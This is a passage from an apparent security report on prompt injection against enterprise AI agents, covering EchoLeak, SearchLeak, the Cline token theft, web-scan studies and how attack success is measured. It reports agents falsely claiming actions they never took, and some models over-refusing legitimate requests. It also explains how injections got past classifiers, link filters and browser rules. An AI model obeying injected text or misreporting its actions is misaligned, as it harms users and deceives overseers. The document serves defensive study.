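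Other pairs of figures are no easier to compare. Ho and colleagues counted clicks, Tan and colleagues also counted unsafe draft replies, and He and colleagues counted simulated transfers and leaked passwords after a long conversation. Meincke and colleagues' models complied about a third of the time with no persuasion at all, so the 16-point increase is a better measure of persuasion's effect than the 51.3% figure. Every study's result also depends on how good the researchers' attacks were. None of these studies gave employees and agents the same messages, the same job and the same means of checking, which a fair comparison would require.

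### What carries over from protecting people

Of the defences against social engineering, limiting authority carries over best to prompt injection. If a support bot can refund at most £50 per customer, a dishonest customer can get no more than £50, whether the bot believed a false story or obeyed an injected command. The company can rely on this limit without knowing which happened or settling the disagreement between OpenAI and The Decoder.

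Requiring a second approval is another defense that carries over from social engineering, as long as the attacker can't influence the approver. In the easier half of He and colleagues' tasks, the agent could contact the user's relatives, who would truthfully deny the attacker's story. Attacks succeeded much more often when nobody was available to ask, though in those tasks the attacker also knew more about the user. In the hardest tasks, accomplices had taken over the channels for checking and confirmed the lie. If the deceived model writes the approval request, the request may also repeat the attacker's story. It is safer for ordinary code to show the approver the actual recipient and data.

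The approval should also be compulsory, because agents rarely check claims on their own. In He and colleagues' tests, every model verified less than 32% of the claims it had reason to check. Some models stayed safe by refusing too much. GPT-5.4 refused 45% of legitimate requests in a separate test.

Monitoring for unusual behaviour works for software as well as for staff. A bank may question a clerk who suddenly makes ten large transfers. It can apply the same rule to an agent, although normal behaviour is harder to define for an agent that does whatever its users ask.

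### What does not carry over

Because employees differ, a phishing email sent to a thousand of them will fool some, while others ignore it and a few become suspicious. Copies of an AI assistant run on the same model, so an email that works on one has a similar chance of working on the rest. The same attack can also work on other companies' models. In Korgul and colleagues' tests, attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1, the weakest model.

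The uniformity also has an advantage, because a developer can correct every copy at once. The Decoder describes an attack, found by OpenAI's own testing system, in which an email caused an agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the out-of-office message the user had requested. After an update, the agent noticed the attempt and asked the user what to do. A new version of the attack might still get through, but no training course could change an entire workforce that quickly.

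Attacks on an assistant take little effort to repeat. If an injection works one time in ten and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of twenty attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The same calculation applies to phishing, and Ho and colleagues' 56% shows the effect of only eight attempts. But employees remember odd messages and warn each other, while an assistant without a memory processes the twentieth email as it did the first. Repetition also weakens per-customer limits. A £50 refund cap per customer allows £10,000 in losses if an attacker can pose as 200 customers, so the company also needs a limit on total refunds.

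When software replaces the human reader, the security operations centre also loses the employee who reports a strange email. At the university's rate of 5.62%, a thousand phishing emails would produce about 56 reports, and one early report could be enough to start an investigation. An assistant may classify an email as suspicious without alerting anyone. Tan and colleagues counted an email as detected if the agent reported, archived or ignored it, or chose to unsubscribe. All four responses protect the user, but only a report would alert a security team. Meincke and colleagues found that models sometimes identified flattery in their written reasoning, but this helps a security team only if the company keeps that text and somebody reads it.

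A model's account of its own actions can also be false. He and colleagues found that agents sometimes claimed to have taken a step, such as calling the police, without making any tool call. They counted 195 such claims by Opus 4.6 across 160 Chinese tasks, and 54 by GPT-6. Adding a safety prompt to GLM-5 cut the attack success rate from 61.8% to 36.9% but raised false claims from 187 to 221. An analyst should therefore look for the tool call before believing that an agent checked something.

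### Deceived employees and malicious insiders

Security teams also watch for malicious insiders, people who deliberately abuse the access their employer gave them. No experiment described here compares monitoring insiders with monitoring AI applications, so the comparison rests on reasoning. If a confidential contract has gone to an outside address, the sender may be an employee about to join a competitor, an employee who believed a fake lawyer, or an email assistant that followed a stranger's instructions. All three had valid access, so the basic log entries could look nearly identical.

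Disloyal and deceived employees differ in what happens before the incident. A disloyal employee has a motive and may prepare for weeks, copying a few files at a time or working late alone. Insider monitoring looks for such patterns, and for events such as a resignation that make them more worrying. A deceived employee shows none of these signs, because the cause is a message that arrived from outside, perhaps only minutes earlier, and is probably still in the mailbox.

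A hijacked assistant resembles a deceived employee in that it has no grievance and no plan to leave. Investigators would find no motive, and the useful evidence is the text the assistant read before it acted. It also resembles an insider in how much it can access, because a service account may have access to many people's mail.

When questioned, the disloyal employee will probably lie, while the deceived one can usually explain what happened and hand over the fake lawyer's email. If an analyst asks the assistant why it sent the contract, it will generate a plausible answer that may be wrong and may even repeat the attacker's story, so the analyst has to reconstruct the event from the recorded inputs and tool calls.

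When an email hijacks an AI assistant, the company should suspend the assistant's account, as it would a malicious insider's, and also find and remove other copies of the email, as it would after a phishing attack. Suspending the account stops the immediate damage, but the email may still be in other employees' mailboxes, where another copy of the assistant could read it the next time someone asks for a summary.

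## Reported attacks on enterprise AI products

Most published reports of prompt injection against business software describe controlled tests by researchers, who reported the flaws to the vendor and published after the fix. A few describe injections that other people sent to working agents, or incidents in which outsiders took over accounts or released software in a company's name. The researchers' tests show that an attack can work, but not that anyone has used it outside a test.

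| Product | Kind of evidence | What was at stake | Known malicious use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak, 2025) | Researchers' demonstration | Emails and files that an employee could open | None |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (SearchLeak, 2026) | Researchers' demonstration | Emails, meetings, files and security codes | None |
| Amazon Kiro (2026) | Researchers' demonstration | Sensitive data on a developer's computer | None reported |
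| Cline's issue-sorting agent (2026) | Confirmed incident | The ability to publish Cline's software | Yes |
| Instagram's support assistant (2026) | Confirmed incident, arguably not prompt injection | Control of customers' accounts | Yes |

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. When an employee asks a question, it searches the mail and files the employee has permission to open and adds what it finds to the model's prompt. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security discovered that an outsider could exploit this search to attack the employer by sending one email. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and the public register of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

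*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack on Copilot from published documents. The attacker had no account at the company and couldn't query Copilot, but could send an employee an email. The email had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. Copilot then followed the email's instructions, and its answer sent confidential details to an outside server as soon as it appeared on the employee's screen. Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to follow a link or open an attachment.

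The attack got through all three of Microsoft's protective layers. A classifier checked incoming text for injected instructions but passed the email. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but didn't recognise every kind of link. A browser rule limited which sites the answer page could contact, but it allowed a Microsoft service that would fetch outside content on request, and the data left through that service.

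Aim's researchers found a gap in each of the three layers and combined the gaps in a single attack, and a patient criminal could do the same. If each layer stopped 90% of attempts and their failures were unrelated, only one attempt in a thousand would get through all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), but that calculation fits an attacker who sends emails at random.

Behind these layers, Copilot did not firmly separate a stranger's email from the company's own documents. Aim called the result an "LLM scope violation". Copilot left its intended scope when it used the company's documents to serve the sender of an email, though it stayed within its permissions because the employee was entitled to open everything it read.

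Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft privately. Microsoft had started repairs by April and finished them in May on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June 2025, and Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both scores measure how much harm an attack could do, not how many attacks occurred.

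Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of someone weaponising prompt injection to take data from an AI system in commercial use. EchoLeak has no known victims, however. The security company Field Effect notes in *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) that researchers had demonstrated similar attacks earlier, though those needed more help from the user or had less reach.

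Reddy and Gujral also judged which of eight defences would stop such an attack. They expected that neither labels marking outside text as untrusted nor software scanning outgoing traffic for personal data would stop the zero-click leak. They expected either stricter limits on the sites that the page could contact or a human approval step to stop it. These are informed opinions, because Reddy and Gujral ran no experiments. Their opinions fit the repairs that Willison collected, most of which closed the route by which data left.

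No customer has published a log showing EchoLeak, and the attack's design suggests that a log might have shown little. Copilot's answer didn't mention the email, and the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image or link. The request leaving the company's network would have gone to a Microsoft address, like much other traffic from an office that uses Microsoft's software. Reddy and Gujral advise companies to record the prompts, the sources the assistant retrieved and its outbound requests. An analyst with all three could connect the stranger's email to the answer that leaked the data.

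Customers may not even have a record of the data being sent out. Another demonstration, ShadowLeak, targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and connected accounts to write reports. The researchers connected it to a Gmail account and got it to send out data from the inbox, and they reported success in every repeated test. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the transfer could be missing from the user's browser and from the employer's monitoring of its own computers. A company would need the supplier's records to investigate such a theft.

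### SearchLeak

A year after EchoLeak became public, the data security vendor Varonis described another way to steal data through Copilot in *SearchLeak* (2026). The attack used the enterprise search page, where employees look for company information. An employee had to click one link to a genuine Microsoft address. Copilot would then search the employee's mailbox, calendar and files and send what it found to the attacker. The mailbox might contain one-time security codes or password-reset links, which could let the attacker into other accounts.

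Three boundaries failed here too. Copilot treated text inside the link as a request from the employee. The safeguard against unsafe content took effect only once the answer was complete, after the browser had begun to display it. The browser rule also allowed the page to contact Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which had a feature that fetched outside addresses. EchoLeak had exploited nearly the same mistake. In both cases the rule checked whether the page was contacting a trusted site, but not what that site would do next.

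Varonis notes that web developers have known for over a decade about servers that fetch any address they receive. The new element was that a link could direct an assistant with access to the whole mailbox.

SearchLeak doesn't fit neatly into either direct or indirect injection, because the attacker wrote the text but Copilot received it as the employee's own input. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy would therefore rank the attacker's text as a user's request. The ordinary code that opened the link could more easily have detected that the employee hadn't typed the text.

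Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, registered it as CVE-2026-42824 and rated it critical, the highest severity level. Thailand's computer emergency response team, ThaiCERT, said in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* that it had found no reports of active exploitation.

A security team has a better chance of finding SearchLeak than EchoLeak, because SearchLeak's instructions are in the link itself. Varonis advises teams to look for Copilot search links that contain web markup or instructions to send out data. ThaiCERT also suggests checking for abnormal connections to Bing's image service. A company that keeps records of the web addresses its staff visit could also search them for past attempts. Neither organisation reports catching an attack with these methods. Varonis also wants employees to report it if Copilot starts searching their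 email without being asked.

### Kiro and the developer's computer

Kiro is Amazon's AI code editor. Its agent reads a programming project, changes files and uses tools on the developer's computer. The security company Mindgard found that a malicious project could make Kiro send sensitive local data to an outside server. According to Mindgard's *Amazon Kiro IDE Data Exfiltration via Filename Prompt Injection*, the company identified the flaw and reported it to Amazon on the same day, 11 December 2025.

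The Hacker News brought the details to a wider audience in August 2026 with *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026). The developer had to open the project in a particular way and then send the agent any message, even one that didn't mention the malicious content. The attack worked whether or not the developer had marked the project as trusted.

Mindgard attributed the failure to the chain of features, not to any one of them. The project's content influenced the agent, the agent could read private data and change the editor's settings, and another feature acted on those settings by contacting the network. Each ability has an ordinary use in a code editor, but the sequence was dangerous because a stranger's file could trigger it. OpenAI tells engineers to look for this source-to-sink problem.

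Amazon says it fixed the flaw in an update on 15 January 2026, five weeks after Mindgard reported it. Kiro runs on the developer's machine, so its users had to install the update themselves, unlike Copilot's customers. The flaw has no CVE number, so a company checking its software against the CVE register would not have found it there. The Hacker News mentions no criminal use and describes no log entry or alert that would reveal an attack.

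Amazon later fixed a separate Kiro flaw, CVE-2026-10591, which the security company Cymulate had reported. According to Amazon's cloud division (AWS, 2026), crafted instructions could make the agent write to sensitive files that the editor would act on when someone opened a folder, which let an outsider run commands on the computer. The bulletin recommends version 0.11 or later and lists no workaround or signs of attack. Both flaws let the agent change files that another part of the editor acted on.

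Researchers keep finding similar flaws. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, for example, describes a zero-click leak from Rovo, the agent Atlassian offers with its project-management software, that occurs despite organisation-wide controls on web search.

### Injections that other people sent

In December 2026, The Hacker News reported that Alibaba Cloud had sent AI agents prompts asking for local data and the agents' operating instructions (*Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents*, 2026). The prompts were part of the company's measures against abuse, and it said it would stop sending them. An injected request in a log may therefore come from a well-known supplier rather than a researcher or criminal. The request is only an attempt unless the agent complies and the data reaches the sender.

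*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing indirect injection tools to use against AI agents. This is evidence of intent, but the tools may not work and may not yet have harmed anyone.

### A stolen publishing token at Cline

Cline makes an AI coding tool of the same name. In December 2025 it set up an agent on GitHub, which hosts its code, to sort the bug reports and requests that people submit there. Anyone with a GitHub account could submit one. The agent used Anthropic's Claude and could run commands on the temporary machine where it worked. In its *Post-mortem* (2026), Cline concedes that this was equivalent to letting every GitHub user run commands on that machine.

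The agent had permission to read Cline's code and edit the submitted reports, but not to change the code or publish software. However, it shared a store of temporary files with the automated job that released a new version of Cline each night. Someone who controlled the agent could tamper with files that the release job would later use. That job had access to Cline's publishing credentials, including an access token for npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages.

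This is the case here that most resembles the hijacking of a service account. The attacker used the low-privilege agent to reach a login that belonged to the company's release software. A review of the agent's own permissions would not have revealed the danger, because the agent was connected to that login through shared storage.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, but Cline didn't act on the report. When Khan published it on 9 February, Cline removed the agent within half an hour and began to replace its credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token. Staff checked their work on a management page that showed no active tokens, but the exposed one was still valid. On 17 February somebody used it to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool.

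That version stayed available for about eight hours. It differed from the previous one only in its version number and an added instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. The attacker could have added something much more harmful. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads, but automated systems also download packages, so the number of affected people may be lower. Cline describes the impact as low and found that nobody had accessed user data. The blog post on which LWN's item is based stresses that OpenClaw has full access to the system and that users hadn't agreed to install it.

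The culprit remains unknown. Khan tested the attack on a copy of Cline's project and denies having tested it openly on the real one, in a statement quoted by the AI Incident Database. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes an unknown actor who exploited the flaw on 17 February, eight days after Khan's disclosure. This account treats the injection and the use of the stolen token as one event, but Cline had removed the agent on 9 February, so nobody could have injected it on the 17th. If the token leaked by this route, the injection happened earlier and the thief used the token on the 17th.

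A public trace supports the earlier date. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* includes a timeline based on GH Archive, a record of public activity on GitHub. On 31 January, nine days before Khan's disclosure, an account whose name was one letter different from that of GitHub's own automation account opened and closed several test reports in Cline's project. The timeline labels this account the attacker, although the test reports alone don't prove that it took the token. They may be the kind of early attempts that David C hoped would serve as a warning. The reports were publicly visible more than two weeks before the unauthorised release.

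Cline doesn't explain what first drew its attention to that release. To look for others, staff checked every version published since 21 December, across four distribution channels, against the company's code or its authorised release runs, and found no more unauthorised versions. They didn't need to find or interpret any injected text, because a release that no authorised run produced is suspicious whatever caused it. Cline's npm releases now carry a cryptographic record of the code and run that produced them, which makes the same check much easier. Khan also found signs of compromise in the nightly release jobs, and Cline credits Khan for this.

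### Password resets by Instagram's support assistant

Meta's AI support assistant for Instagram helped users who had lost access to their accounts and could have a password-reset link sent to them. In spring 2026, attackers took over other people's accounts by asking the assistant to accept an email address the attackers controlled. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that pro-Iranian images appeared on the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. The hackers also boasted of taking short account names with a resale value of more than half a million dollars.

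Meta told authorities in Maine that the incident had potentially affected 20,225 people, SecurityWeek reported. This is an upper limit, because some of the people who reset passwords through the assistant probably owned the accounts. The count excludes accounts with two-factor authentication, and the hackers said their method failed against those.

This may not have been prompt injection. Meta told Nebraska's attorney general in its *Incident Notification* (2026) that the assistant "worked properly", and blamed a bug in separate code that failed to check that the email address belonged to the account. Willison (2026) thought the attack hardly qualified as prompt injection, since the attackers had simply asked for what they wanted. In an interview with Krebs on Security, the threat researcher Ian Goldin compared it to the social engineering of human support staff.

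Under the broad definition, the attackers' request was a direct injection. But a plain web form with the same missing check would have given them the same accounts, so the incident is weak evidence about how easily language models obey injected text. It is much better evidence for enforcing limits outside the model, since a working check on the email address would have stopped the attackers however persuasive they were.

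Meta says it disabled the assistant on 31 May, the day it discovered the attacks. It also cancelled the reset links, made the affected users prove their identity again, and promised to repair the check before bringing the assistant back. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that a Meta spokesperson declared the problem fixed on Monday, 1 June, but that on Tuesday more users reported losing their accounts and members of the hackers' channels claimed that the method still worked.

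The attacks began on 17 April, according to the Maine filing as reported by Gizmodo, and continued for 44 days before Meta discovered them. Meta discovered them on the same day that instructions began to spread on Telegram, and hasn't said whether an internal alert or the publicity came first. Each attack involved a reset link sent to an address with no previous connection to the account, which a simple rule could flag. Meta counted the resets afterwards, which suggests that it had the relevant records during those six weeks.

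### What case reports cannot show

Outsiders could see the effects of both confirmed incidents, since anyone could view a defaced Instagram account or download the altered Cline package. But if an email assistant sent a stolen contract to a competitor, the competitor would have no reason to mention it and the company might never find out. Neither confirmed incident was a silent theft from a company's mailbox, which EchoLeak showed to be possible. Such thefts may be rare, or companies may fail to notice them, and case reports aren't enough to tell which.

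A vendor's statement that it knows of no exploitation has the same weakness. Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak is some evidence that no attacks occurred, because Microsoft can examine records on its own servers that its customers never see. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely Microsoft would have been to notice an attack. If it would have noticed only one attack in twenty, for example, the statement would mean little. Microsoft hasn't published an estimate of its detection rate.

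Demonstrations also give a skewed picture because researchers choose which products to examine. Varonis and Mindgard sell security products or services, and a flaw in software from Microsoft or Amazon brings them more attention than one in a small firm's internal support bot. A product with no published flaws may be safe, or it may not have been tested.

Even a complete list of published incidents would not show how often successful attacks occur, because it would omit those that nobody noticed or disclosed. Two published incidents would be equally consistent with four successful attacks, half of which became public, and with 2,000, of which one in a thousand did.

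## What scans of the public web have found

Prompt injection attempts are easier to count on the public web than inside companies, because anyone can download a large archive of pages and search it for text written to steer AI models. Two teams published such searches in 2026, but only one gave the numbers needed to calculate a rate. Several security companies have also described injections they came across on live websites.

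### How the searches worked

Both teams used Common Crawl, a free archive that saves 2 to 3 billion web pages in each monthly snapshot. Google searched several snapshots and reported its results in April 2026. It first looked for well-known phrases, such as those that tell a model to disregard its instructions. It then used its Gemini model to assess the intent of each passage and whether it looked out of place in its document, and people checked the results. Searching for phrases alone was unreliable because most matches came from research papers, blog posts and security articles that quoted injections to explain them.

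Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion URLs, about half of the October 2025 snapshot. They looked for 3,963 phrases, drawn from earlier research with variations in wording, and found 27,860 matches. The researchers grouped similar matches, labelled many groups as a whole and reviewed the unresolved matches individually. They confirmed 12,075 matches (43%) as injections, while more than half were harmless.

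### One URL in about 100,000

The confirmed injections were on 9,676 of the 1.2 billion URLs, or about one in 124,000. The paper's headline figures, about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, are higher because they include results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. The researchers searched those engines only for pages that matched their phrases, so these extra results can't be used to estimate a rate.

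Counting websites instead of pages gives a similar result, with injections on 285 of 24.8 million hosts, or one in 87,000. But far fewer people may be responsible for the injections than the page count suggests. In the combined collection, 54 recurring templates accounted for 95% of the injections, and four of the ten most common templates each appeared on a single host. A site owner can put an injection on hundreds of pages by adding one line to a shared page layout.

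An agent that read 1,000 random pages a day would encounter an injected page about once every four months. Real agents don't choose pages at random. They may read mostly popular sites, and Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular. But an agent that searches job listings would probably encounter more injections than average.

### Who plants the text and why

Site operators planted 80.6% of the Common Crawl injections on their own sites for AI visitors to read. Another 17.6% were in material that other people had supplied to a platform, such as job adverts. The remaining 1.8%, or 220 injections, were in comments, forum posts and other user contributions.

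The table below groups the injections in the combined collection by their apparent aim. Some had more than one aim, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI's work, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
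| Replace the AI's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain secrets or the AI's own instructions | 13 | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive, but this is debatable when people put the injected text on their own sites. A photographer who tells AI crawlers to output random numbers may only want them to leave the photographs alone. The researchers see the conflict between content owners and automated data collection as the main setting for these injections.

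Some employers put injections in job adverts that expose AI-written applications, and some candidates plant injections that tell screening software to rank them first. The collection contained 48 injections that promoted a candidate.

Google found a similar mixture of pranks, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away. One page tried to lure agents to a second page that never finished loading. Some website authors only wanted AI summaries to include useful context. Google also found a few attempts to steal data, including one that it judged to be a website author's experiment. It found some commands to delete a user's files, but thought they were unlikely to work. It saw no significant use of the more advanced data theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

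Attempts to obtain secrets made up less than 0.1% of Khodayari and colleagues' collection. They could still matter to a company because they mainly targeted customer support agents, which may have access to customer records and internal systems.

### What security companies found

Security companies look for malicious pages, so their examples tend to be more serious than those in a broad sample of the web and can't show how common such pages are. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), from Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, Unit 42, describes a scam page that the team first reported in December 2025. The page advertised military glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. It also contained 24 injection attempts meant to make an AI system that reviews adverts approve the scam. Unit 42 believes this was the first reported attack of its kind, but knows of no confirmed case in which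 one worked on a real ad-checking system.

Unit 42 rates injections by the harm their authors seem to intend. Making a model produce nonsense is low severity, influencing a hiring decision is medium, fraud is high and destroying data is critical. The rating doesn't depend on whether any agent could carry out the request, so a single line telling an AI to delete its database counts as critical even if its author meant it as a joke. Google found similar commands and attributed most to people running experiments or playing pranks.

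Forcepoint, another security company, searched live sites for a few common phrases. *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (2026), by its researcher Sewani, describes ten of the pages it found. One contained instructions for an agent to make a $5,000 PayPal payment, and another contained a request for donations. A third contained a request for a secret API key, a credential that lets software use a service, but it may have been an exercise because the same text mentioned a "flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking contest. A fourth contained instructions for models to credit the site's author and keep repeating the word "cows".

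Sewani argues that the shared wording across sites suggests organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues also found heavy reuse but no evidence of coordination. Reuse can also arise when site owners copy a popular line from one another. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) compares the Google and Forcepoint reports and notes that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

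Two campaigns reported by the security company Zscaler in July 2026 look more like ordinary fraud. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a fake documentation page for a programming library, with instructions for coding agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and included text telling agents that it was genuine. In both campaigns the scammers manipulated search results to make agents more likely to find their sites, which is another reason a rate for random pages may understate the risk.

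The $3 price may have been deliberate. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that such a small sum could stay within an agent's spending limit and avoid fraud alerts. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the page requested. The site also tried to cheat human developers, so even a matching payment wouldn't have proved that an agent sent it.

### How often models obeyed the planted text

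Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the injections they had found could influence a model. They chose 100 different injections at random, each with a page containing it, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four formats, which made 5,200 trials. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6%.

Models obeyed the instruction in 3.9% of trials when they received only the page's plain text, compared with 1.1% when they received its underlying code. The researchers think the code contains clues that the instruction is hidden from human visitors, and that converting the page to plain text removes those clues. The smallest models obeyed most often, in 8% of the plain-text trials.

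Some of the low figures overstate the models' resistance to injection. When models received the server's entire response, they followed the injected instruction in only 0.2% of trials, but 25.8% of those trials ended in an error because the input was too long for some models, which isn't evidence of resistance. Models can also recognise a malicious instruction and still follow it, as happened in six trials.

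The models in this experiment could only write summaries, but Zscaler also gave an agent tools for browsing and making payments and tested it in isolation with 26 models. Four of them made the fraudulent payment. Two others, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, accepted the fake DeBank site as legitimate when they had no trusted reference to the real one. None made this mistake when they could compare the two sites.

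Four out of 26 (about 15%) is a share of models, while 1.6% is a share of trials, so the two can't be compared directly. The attacks also differed. Many of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected were blunt demands for nonsense unrelated to writing a summary, whereas buying a licence key is a plausible step in fixing a programming error. The 1.6% figure therefore doesn't show that a well-designed fraud will nearly always fail.

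### Evidence of growth

Google repeated its search on snapshots from different months and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It didn't publish the counts, so the rise could have been from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The size of the snapshots also varies, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for this. The figure is weak evidence of a lasting trend, though it fits the company's view that interest is growing.

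Khodayari and colleagues recovered 8,620 older copies of the pages they had found, dating from about a year earlier, and 65.8% of these already contained an injection. This method favours long-lived injections because it leaves out any that site owners removed before October 2025. When the researchers revisited the live pages in January 2026, they could no longer find about a third of the injections that had been in ordinary page content. Some owners had probably removed the text, but some sites may have shown the researchers' automated browser a different page.

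Criminals are also selling tools that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing injections. In *Notes from Underground*, the security company Proofpoint reported finding subscriptions advertised on closed criminal forums from about $150 a month. Underhill's August 2026 report on these tools is based on Proofpoint's report, which Tarre (2026) covered on 30 July in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*.

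Proofpoint describes the tools as experimental and doubts that an agent would process the instruction in one sample PDF as the seller intended. It hasn't seen criminals use emails containing prompt injections regularly or on a large scale. It suspects they have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well.

### Alibaba Cloud's messages to AI agents

The sender in the Alibaba Cloud case was a company defending its own service. In December 2026 a developer wrote on V2EX, a Chinese forum, that the company's official command-line tool had started returning errors after about an hour of normal use. Some of the tool's responses contained a long English text addressed to the AI agent running it, with a request for the computer's login name and public IP address and the agent's model, task and instructions.

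The developer sent none of this, and The Hacker News found no sign that any agent had. Alibaba Cloud hasn't said whether it received any data. The company said a high rate of requests had triggered a measure meant to separate suspicious automated traffic from ordinary use. That doesn't fully explain what the developer saw, because a single request could produce the text if it carried the tool's exact identifier. Small changes to the identifier brought back ordinary errors. The evidence comes from one person's computer, and another forum user couldn't reproduce the behaviour, but the company has confirmed that it sent such prompts.

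Many website owners also use injections to identify AI visitors, but Alibaba Cloud asked for much more information, in replies to its own customers. The developer checked the connection's security certificate and confirmed that the replies came from the genuine service. A company that trusts every authenticated reply from a supplier would have passed this text to its agents.

A search of Common Crawl would not have found the text, because Alibaba Cloud returned it only for particular requests. Khodayari and colleagues warn that a malicious website could do the same, showing an injection to certain AI agents and a clean page to everyone else.

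### What the scans miss

Khodayari and colleagues searched for known phrases, so they describe their count as a lower bound and acknowledge that they may have missed injections in other languages, in images or in unfamiliar wording. The choice of phrases also affects which kinds of injection the search finds. Of the injections they found, 99% tried to replace the model's task outright, but many of the search phrases were commands to do that. The same search could easily miss an injection like OpenAI's example, an email about a restructuring that read like routine office correspondence.

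Common Crawl also leaves out pages behind a login, including most social media, and it has no access to the private mail and internal documents that an enterprise assistant mainly reads. The email in the EchoLeak attack, for example, would not have appeared in any public archive. Attackers can also choose who receives an email, so the rate of one URL in 100,000 can't be applied to an inbox. Injected emails may be much rarer than that at most companies and much more common at a company that an attacker has targeted.

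Planted text shows only what its author wanted to happen. The archive does not record whether an agent read the page or followed the instruction. Any such record would be in the logs of the company that runs the agent or of its suppliers.

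## How often models obey injected instructions in tests

To measure how often agents obey injected instructions, testers give an agent a legitimate task, such as summarising the morning's mail, and place a competing instruction in something it will read, such as a message asking it to send a contract to an outside address. The mailbox, contract and address are all invented. Afterwards, the testers check whether the agent wrote the summary and whether it sent the contract. They check both because an agent that refused to open any mail would never leak a contract but would also be useless.

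AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, pairs a user's task with an attacker's task and checks the outcome automatically. Testers using it can still define success differently. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) ran a contest on AgentDojo in which an attack counted only if the agent completed both tasks. Their automated attacks had to achieve only the attacker's task. If an agent sent a contract as the attacker wanted but did not write the summary the user had requested, the attack would fail under the contest's rule and succeed under the rule for automated attacks.

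### Attempts and scenarios

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports attack success rates in two common ways. The attempt-level rate is the share of all attempts that succeed. The scenario-level rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. A scenario is a particular combination of task, tools and attacker's goal.

Repeated attempts can make the chance of at least one success much higher than the chance per attempt, as with phishing emails. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

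In practice, some scenarios are much weaker than others, so attempts aren't independent. Suppose a test has 100 scenarios with 100 attempts at each, and 1% of all attempts succeed. If every scenario is equally weak, attackers will break about 63 of them. If every attempt succeeds in one scenario and none succeed in the other 99, attackers will break only one.

Published results tend to fall between these extremes. In one of Anthropic's coding tests, the attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios against the model Opus 5, and 2.68% of attempts succeeded. If the attempts had been independent and each had that chance of success, the attacker would have broken practically all 40 scenarios instead of 27. So a buyer can't calculate the scenario-level rate from the attempt-level rate or vice versa, and a scenario-level rate means little without the number of attempts. OpenAI's 50% for the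 restructuring email and the 1.6% for summaries of web pages were both attempt-level rates.

### Public competitions

Some of the largest tests are red-teaming competitions, in which people try to break a system so that its developers can learn from the failures. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. More than 62,000 of these attempts led a model to break one of the organisers' rules.

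Indirect injection had an average success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct injection. The gap was widest for prohibited actions, at 36.8% versus 4.2%. This may be because a user who demands a forbidden action openly conflicts with the developer's rules, while a request inside a document can look like part of the task. The 62,000 successes were only about 3.4% of the 1.8 million attempts, so these averages are not shares of that total.

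When the organisers reused a subset of the attacks, the success rate came close to 100% within ten queries for most models. The attacks also worked on models that had not been in the competition.

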